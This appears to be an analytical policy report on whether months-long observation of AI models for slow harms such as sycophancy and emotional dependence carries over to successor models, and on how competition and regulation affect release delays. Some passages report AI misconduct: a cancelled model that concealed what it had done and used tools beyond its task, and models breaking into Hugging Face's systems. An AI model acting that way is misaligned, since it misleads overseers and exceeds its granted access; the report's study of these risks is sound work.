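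People who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after using the chatbot than those who had no chatbot, although most of the experts surveyed had expected it to push people further apart. The users seem to have learned something useful from it despite its flattery. When the researchers made the chatbot more flattering, the benefit shrank, but people still didn't move apart. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot, and newer models were no more so than older ones.

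These were short conversations about single decisions, so the result is little evidence about someone who confides in a chatbot every night for seven months. It is still a reason to ask separately whether the successor behaves in the same way and whether that behaviour harms people.

### When the old test misses the new harm

Repeating an old test on a successor model detects a harm only if the harm still takes the same form. For *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) collected 450,000 completions of phrases such as "Women can" and "Men can" from OpenAI models between GPT-2 and GPT-5. In the early models, texts about women often contained sexual violence. This had disappeared by GPT-4, and software that detects offensive language rated the new texts as harmless.

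On another measure, how respectfully texts portray each group, the gap between women and men grew in later models. Texts about women also became less varied in topic relative to texts about men. GPT-5 named breast cancer in 7% of its texts about men and in none of its texts about women.

The breast cancer result may partly come from the wording. "Men can get breast cancer" is a common correction of a mistaken belief, so it is a natural way to complete "Men can". The growing gap is also based on only 15 data points, two of which are GPT-5 with different instructions. Even so, a developer can remove what a test detects and leave a related harm that the test was not designed to find.

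An improved score may also hide a different fault. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) tested how often models change an answer when a user suggests another one. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. When the same suggestion came from a source described as reliable, Sonnet 5 accepted it 98% of the time and Opus 5 only 27%. Opus 5 was therefore less likely to change its answer in general, even when it should have. A developer who ran only the first test might replace a sycophantic model with one that is hard to correct.

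### Rules that let a new model rely on an old one

Regulators also have to decide when a safety assessment of one model can cover the next. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act, has a category for "similarly safe or safer" models. For each serious risk, a developer may compare its new model with a "safe reference model". The new one qualifies under three conditions:

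1. The developer can't foresee any materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on quick tests of the relevant capabilities, apart from negligible differences.
3. No known difference in its design, behaviour or safeguards is likely to increase the risk.

The developer can then skip some of the work, including evaluation by independent outsiders. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped. OpenAI releases two or three models in that time.

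These conditions suit risks that grow with a model's capabilities, such as help with building a weapon, but emotional dependence may have more to do with a chatbot's manner. A frontier successor will usually be too capable to qualify, so the exemption mainly applies to smaller, cheaper models, which may account for much of everyday use. The third condition should exclude a cheap model with a riskier manner, but only if the developer already knows that manner matters, and it may not know this yet if the harm is slow to appear.

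Since 1976, the United States has let manufacturers sell a new medical device if it is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, under a process called 510(k). The two must have the same purpose, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety. Most devices that use this route don't need a clinical trial. Once the FDA has cleared a device, another manufacturer can use it as the comparison for the next one.

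This lets manufacturers make small improvements without years of testing, but the differences can add up. DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that moves inside a metal cup, reached American patients through 510(k). *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced its chain of equivalence back more than five decades, through 95 devices. Among the oldest were metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had already abandoned because too many failed.

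DePuy recalled the ASR hips worldwide in 2010, after about 93,000 people had received one. British records showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years. Each change from one design to the next had looked small, and the FDA had not required a clinical trial of the final design.

The EU's rule partly protects against such a chain, because a new reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment itself. A developer can add protection by comparing each new model with a fixed older one as well, which is the same remedy as for small increases in dependence.

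### What remains after a model is replaced

How long an old model stays available depends on the product. Anthropic gives programmers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model. According to Anthropic's published dates, Claude 3 Opus was available for 22 months, the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 16 months, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.1 for about 12 months each. OpenAI can remove models from ChatGPT much sooner. It removed GPT-5.1 after 118 days, although it kept GPT-4o for 21 months.

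These differences determine whether anyone can compare model N with model N+4. Researchers had 69 days to test both Opus 4.1 and its fourth successor, Opus 4.8, before Anthropic retired the older model. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT 120 days before releasing its fourth successor, GPT-5.6. Retirement can also disrupt a study already under way. Google withdrew Gemini 2.0 Flash before Huang and colleagues had finished their work, so they had to use Gemini 2.5 Flash for the later conversations.

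A long service life also means old models stay in use after their successors arrive. With a new Opus model every 71 days and a service life of a year, about five are available to programmers at any time. A company that has built a product on one of them has little reason to switch before it must. A harm discovered in model N after nine months may therefore still be affecting people. The model's developer can respond by retiring it early, whatever the developer decides about model N+4.

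A retired chatbot model can still affect its successor's replies in conversations that began with the older model. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1, it moved people's existing conversations to newer models, whose input then included the older model's replies. When Moore and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 earlier messages from conversations that people had held mostly with GPT-4o, the share of replies that encouraged a personal relationship rose by about six percentage points for every 100 messages added, and the share that supported delusions rose by about four. A person who moves to a safer model in the middle of a long conversation may benefit less than someone who starts a new conversation.

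Developers of open-weight models can't retire them, because they publish the model's parameters for anyone to download. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM-2 and took it down within about a day, saying they had forgotten a required test for toxic language. Other people had already downloaded it, and copies were soon online again. Huang and colleagues found that the open-weight models they tested failed around 60% of the checks and showed no clear improvement over time. If these behaviours prove harmful, a better successor will help only the people who switch to it.

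Researchers can use an open-weight model as a fixed reference for as long as somebody keeps a copy. Wyer and colleagues, for example, could include GPT-2 in their comparison because anyone can still run it.

### When a soak of model N helps with model N+4

A simple calculation shows how quickly evidence can lose its value over four releases. Suppose that any new model has a 20% chance of causing a certain slow harm. Each successor either inherits the property from the model before it, whether harmful or harmless, or starts afresh with the same 20% chance. If r is the chance of inheriting, the chance that model N+4 is harmful is

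20% + 80% × r⁴ if the soak found that model N was harmful, and

20% × (1 − r⁴) if it found that model N was harmless.

| Chance that each model inherits the property | Risk from N+4 if N was harmful | Risk from N+4 if N was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 85% | 4% |
| 90% | 72% | 7% |
| 70% | 39% | 15% |
| 50% | 25% | 19% |

Suppose also that the developer holds back any model with more than a 25% chance of causing the harm. Without a soak, it would release model N+4, because the risk is 20%. If each model has a 90% chance of inheriting the property, a bad result for model N changes that decision. If that chance is only 50%, even the worst possible result from nine months of observation leaves the risk at 25%, so the developer still releases the model.

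Nobody has measured r for a slow harm, but it is probably high when the harm is caused by a part of the training that the developer has kept. A soak that traced dependence to a reward for approval would be useful for model N+4 if OpenAI still used that reward, even if the rate of flattery had halved since model N. It would be much less useful if it had found only that users of model N were more dependent than other people. Developers know which parts they have kept, but outside researchers usually don't.

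A more capable successor may also strengthen some mechanisms of harm. If people lose a skill because they hand over the work, a model that can do more of the work gives them even less reason to practise. The harm found for model N would then be closer to a minimum for model N+4. Finding no harm from model N would be weak evidence that N+4 is harmless, since people may not have trusted model N with enough of their work to lose the skill.

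Iacono suggests a quick way to check whether a finding still applies: choose a small set of the most revealing cases in advance and run them on the successor. For flattery, these could be a few hundred conversations in which model N flattered users who later became dependent. The developer could run them on model N+4 in a day. If the new model behaves the same way, the old result is probably still relevant. If it doesn't, the harm is less likely to arise in this way, but it may arise in others. The check also assumes that the behaviour still leads to the same harm, which is the comparability assumption from the surrogate index. Iacono leaves it to future research to determine whether such small tests predict the result of repeating a whole study.

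The soak remains useful for harms that have already changed people or institutions, even if model N+4 is completely different. A university that finds its students have learned less can offer them extra teaching, and a hospital can make its doctors do some examinations without AI, because these decisions depend on what happened to the people who used model N. Those earlier effects also matter to how the next study should begin, since many of the first users of model N+4 will already have spent a year or more with its predecessors. Researchers who ignore this could blame the new model for a skill that people lost before its release.

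## Whether a developer can wait while rivals release

While a developer soaks a model for nine months, its competitors release newer ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause or delay new models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" if rival labs continued. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, uses a mathematical model to explain that decision as a predictable result of competition.

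### Why both companies release too early

In Qi's model, two companies each develop one AI model and choose when to release it. The longer a company works on its model, the better the model gets, though each extra month adds less. The first company to release wins a larger share of the market, because customers build on its product and then find it hard to switch. A company that releases at time t earns

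e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s.

Here q(t) is the model's quality after time t, v is the value customers get from that quality, and s is the company's market share. The first factor discounts later profits at rate r. A poor model also harms other people, and this harm falls as quality improves. The company doesn't pay for the harm, so it isn't in the formula.

In Qi's main example, the first company gets 70% of the market and the second gets 30%. The discount rate is 10%, and quality at time t is 1 − e^(−t), which rises towards a maximum of 1. If one unit of time is a year, a company with no rival would release after 2.4 years, when its model had reached 91% of its possible quality. The whole market would then have a present value of 0.715.

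Suppose that both companies plan to release on that date. Each expects half the market, or 0.36. But a company that releases a day earlier gets 0.50 and leaves its rival with 0.21, so the rival plans to go a day earlier still. They keep undercutting each other until being first with a poor model pays no more than being second with a good one. That happens after 0.38 years, about four and a half months:

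| | Time of release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|
| First company in a race | 0.38 years | 32% |
| Company with no rival | 2.40 years | 91% |
| Best date for society | 2.64 years | 93% |

In this example, companies release earlier than society would want mostly because they are racing each other. A company with no rival also ignores the harm to others, but it waits almost as long as society would want.

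Qi concludes that both companies release at 0.38 years. With these payoffs, however, the second company would earn 0.21 by waiting until 2.40 years and only 0.15 by releasing alongside its rival. Both still release before the best date for society, but only the first does so by much, so the model better explains why a leader would rush than why the whole industry would.

The result depends heavily on how much of the market the first company to release gets. If it got 55%, it would wait 1.05 years and release at 65% quality. Qi also finds that more competitors lead to an earlier first release, which would put safety in conflict with antitrust policy. With three companies, the first release comes at 0.17 years, but only because Qi assumes that the leader keeps 70% of the market however many rivals it has. If a third company cut the leader's share to 50% and left the others 25% each, the first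 release would come at 0.47 years, later than with two companies.

For slow societal harms, the theoretical model's least suitable assumption is that a better AI model does less harm. This is reasonable for an AI model that makes dangerous mistakes. But a chatbot that is better company could make more people dependent on it, and extra months of development wouldn't prevent that unless someone was observing the users. The theoretical model also assumes that each company releases only once. In reality, a developer that comes second in November can be first in December, so losing one round matters less.

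### Whether a compulsory delay could backfire

Qi claims that a compulsory delay would make matters worse. If a law required a fixed wait between declaring a model finished and releasing it, and banned changes in between, Qi argues that companies would still race to be first on the market, so they would declare their models finished earlier by exactly the length of the wait. Release dates would stay the same, and the public would get worse models. In Qi's example, a wait of about ten weeks would cut quality at release from 32% to 17%.

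This conclusion doesn't follow from Qi's equations. A delay of length Δ multiplies the first company's payoff by e^(−rΔ), because its profits arrive later, and multiplies the second company's payoff by the same factor, so the two payoffs are still equal at 0.38 years. The first company stops development when it would have without the delay, and the public gets the same model ten weeks later. Qi derives this equality and then subtracts the delay without justification.

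A delay could still lower quality if a company had to release by a date that the rule doesn't change. Suppose an American developer faces a 90-day wait before release and expects an exempt foreign competitor to release in early June. To be first, the American developer has to freeze its model in early March, so its customers get a model with three months' less work in it. This is a stronger reason to make the rule cover every serious competitor than to reject delays altogether.

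Qi accepts that the problem disappears if a developer may keep improving its model during the wait. Most of the waiting periods proposed in 2026 let developers continue training. A soak for slow harms does require freezing the model, because observers have to study the version that people will eventually use. But the developer can work on successors while that model is frozen for nine months.

The calculation also leaves out what people might learn during the delay, which is the purpose of a soak. Qi acknowledges that a delay might be worthwhile if it helped screen out bad models.

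### How far behind a soak would leave a developer

Two measurements give a rough idea of how much a developer loses by waiting. The median lead at the top of Epoch AI's capability index is seven weeks. Epoch AI also finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index, which is about 2 points a month.

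Suppose that a developer at the frontier starts to hold back every model for a fixed time, and that its rivals do not:

| Soak period | Compared with the median lead | Points behind the frontier | Compared with the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.3 times as long | about 1 | about 7 points better |
| 90 days | 1.8 times as long | about 6 | about 2 points better |
| 270 days | 5.5 times as long | about 18 | about 10 points worse |

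The 14-day soak looks manageable. A one-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty in a typical score, and the developer would still lead for five weeks instead of seven. With a 90-day soak, a typical model would come out six weeks after a rival had overtaken it. With a 270-day soak, the developer would be charging for a model clearly worse than one that customers could download. The gap would be slightly larger than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

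These estimates assume steady progress and don't directly measure revenue. A software company that pays for a coding agent may switch as soon as a better one appears. People who chat with a model every day seem much slower to leave. ChatGPT kept gaining users during the almost 15 months when GPT-4o was its default model, though OpenAI updated the model repeatedly. This suggests that a developer could soak-test a chatbot's default model for longer than a coding model without losing most of its users. Emotional dependence is also more likely to develop among users of the chatbot than among users of the coding model.

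A developer that delays only the public release loses sales but can still use the model for research, while delaying training or internal use also makes its future models arrive later. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. Six weeks is almost as long as the median lead, and Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

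### Signs that competition shortens testing

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 is a well-known example of a developer rushing to respond to a rival. Google released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November, and it beat OpenAI's models on important benchmarks. According to Qi, Altman declared a "Code Red" inside the company and moved staff and resources from planned products to the response. GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro.

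OpenAI's quick release of GPT-5.2 brought it roughly level with Google. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.1 at 149.7, Gemini 3 Pro at 153.5 and GPT-5.2 at 153.7, and the last two scores are too close to show which model is better. Qi adds that industry sources described models being released "without a lot of holding time", over the objections of employees who wanted delays, but doesn't identify the sources. OpenAI may already have had GPT-5.2 nearly ready when Google released its model, so the short interval doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped any checks.

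Outside testers provide more direct evidence. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some say that developers now give them far less time with a model before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers may also have to share one connection with a usage limit, so they can't run large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, blames the fact that the arrangement is voluntary, since testers who depend on a company's goodwill for access "have to stay on their good side". Axios doesn't give the number of testers affected, and even weeks of testing wouldn't reveal a slow harm. But if competition can shorten a two-week test, a nine-month soak would be under much greater pressure.

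Some safety policies explicitly take competition into account. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its safeguards against severe risks. The clause allows OpenAI to relax those safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

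These conditions make the clause less permissive than it sounds. Still, if several companies had similar clauses, one careless competitor could give all of them a reason to relax their safeguards. The same revision removed persuasion from the risks the policy tracks, so a model's gradual influence on people's opinions wouldn't trigger the safeguards.

### Delays that developers accepted anyway

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed a flagship model while its main rival carried on. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in GPT-6 Astra. The company expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 18 August it was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic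 insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it to continue.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after it announced the slowdown. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model had reached the critical level and describes stronger protections against harmful hacking. OpenAI was therefore willing to lose time to its competitors, but only a few weeks.

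Later that month OpenAI went further and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises an interview that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, gave to The Wall Street Journal. In tests, the model didn't follow instructions closely enough and concealed what it had or hadn't done. It also used outside tools and took actions beyond its task without asking. Geo News reports in *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI confirmed the cancellation.

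Cancelling a flagship model costs more than postponing it, because the company has already paid to train it. But OpenAI lost little time when it cancelled one. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after the cancelled model was due. That was 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, close to OpenAI's average interval of 67 days. A developer with another model coming soon can abandon one without losing much time, which is a point in favour of frequent releases.

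Academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision but didn't want to rely on companies to make it. Fazl Barez of Oxford University called for independent oversight and warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm.

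Anthropic has also held back, delaying its next training run and pausing general releases of new advanced models. Amodei argues that such restraint can help a company commercially, because talented people prefer to work for a responsible one. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This could make waiting less of a commercial disadvantage, but he offers no figures, and Anthropic's retreat in February suggests that the effect has limits.

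The US government caused other delays in mid-2026, when it limited early access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 because of concerns about misuse. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let Commerce Department officials evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Those evaluations cover cybersecurity, misuse and national security.

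The public knows little about how the government decides. On 9 September, a group of policy advocates asked President Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind these reviews (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). While the framework stays confidential, a developer's competitors can't be sure they would face the same delay.

These cases show that a developer can sometimes wait while rivals release, but they are weak evidence that one would delay a release over a slow harm. A model that deceives its user or breaks into other systems fails a test before release, and the developer can expect angry customers and lawsuits if it releases the model anyway. Fear of misuse can delay a release for a similar reason, because officials can describe the attack they want to prevent.

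A slow harm gives the developer much less reason to stop. It produces no failed test in the first weeks, and users may like the model that is harming them. Some of the harm may fall on people who aren't customers, such as job applicants or taxpayers who fund a school. A nine-month soak would be about ten times as long as the 27 days between the announcement and release of GPT-6 Astra, and the developer would have to begin it without knowing of any fault.

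### Making the wait common to all

If all competitors wait equally long, none falls behind the others. In Qi's example, two companies that could credibly promise to wait 2.4 years would give society almost the same benefit as the best possible rule. But each company must be able to check whether the other has kept its promise, and to punish it if it hasn't. Public releases are easy to see, so an agreed delay before release is easier to check than an agreed limit on internal research.

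Qi prefers a minimum standard that every model must meet before release. A tax on harm helps less, closing only 54% of the welfare gap in the example, because companies still want to be first. A standard works well when a regulator can test for the fault. Nobody has such a test for a harm that takes nine months to appear, so the developer would have to wait nine months to prove that its model complied. Qi recognises this difficulty in the EU's AI rules, where a standard that officials can't define precisely may act as a delay.

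#### The White House accord

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight. The risks the accord lists include cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack other systems.

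The accord covers most of the leading American developers, which is its main advantage over a promise by one company. But it contains no waiting period and no provision for monitoring effects on jobs, learning or mental health, and it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei described it as only "a start". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use those meetings to discuss a common way of studying slow harms, but a common release date would be legally risky.

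#### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to release new models for nine months, their customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might treat the agreement like a cartel's decision to cut production. Good intentions may not make the agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

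In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, which includes xAI. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The suit may fail, since executives can share an opinion without agreeing to act on it, but it still gives company lawyers a reason to discourage talks about release dates. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

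A company can still decide on its own to wait, and a law requiring every company to wait would make a private agreement unnecessary. Sharing methods for measuring dependence or loss of skill would probably carry less legal risk than agreeing on release dates, because each company would remain free to release when it likes.

#### Bills before Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, would require companies to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their models. Rep. Ted Lieu's office is pressing Congress to pass it this year. If a study found a slow harm, the act would give the developer a way to respond. But it would not require anyone to carry out the study or delay a release until the study was complete.

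The publication Transformer reported in December that broader bills would create a federal regulator with the power to block dangerous models. One draft, the SAFE AI Act, would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a regulator could impose the same delay on every developer in the United States, which no company can do. But it would presumably need evidence of danger to block a particular model, and evidence of a slow harm arrives months after release. It would need a separate power to require observation of models that look safe.

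Amodei's outline for a law has five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators based inside each company, speed limits on self-improvement, and slower progress at the frontier. None specifically covers following users for months. The evaluators come closest, because they would have continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has already begun to work with such evaluators, but their job is to check safety practices, report incidents and assess alignment. A law could widen that job to include long studies of users, with privacy protections.

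#### China

An American rule would not cover the Chinese developers who make many of the best open-weight models. Their models now lag closed American models by four months, so they would match an American model about five months before it finished a nine-month observation period. Customers could then switch to models that had not been observed at all. The lag might grow if Chinese developers depend on copying the outputs of public American models, because they would also have to wait for those models to be released.

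Since August 2023, China has required public generative AI services to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment before release. Qi reports thousands of approved filings by October 2025. Beijing could use this process to delay releases, but an assessment before release can't show how months of use affect people.

Cooperation between the two governments is at a much earlier stage. In September they took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would help with a sudden event such as an escaped agent, but not with a gradual harm. Amodei wants broader cooperation but warns that each side would struggle to verify what the other was doing. Release dates would be easier to verify than research, but neither government has agreed to delay releases.

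None of these routes yet requires observing social effects for months. A law could require every large developer to run a nine-month holdout study of each model and publish the results. Developers would not have to wait for the study to finish before releasing their next model, so they could still release it on the same day as their rivals.
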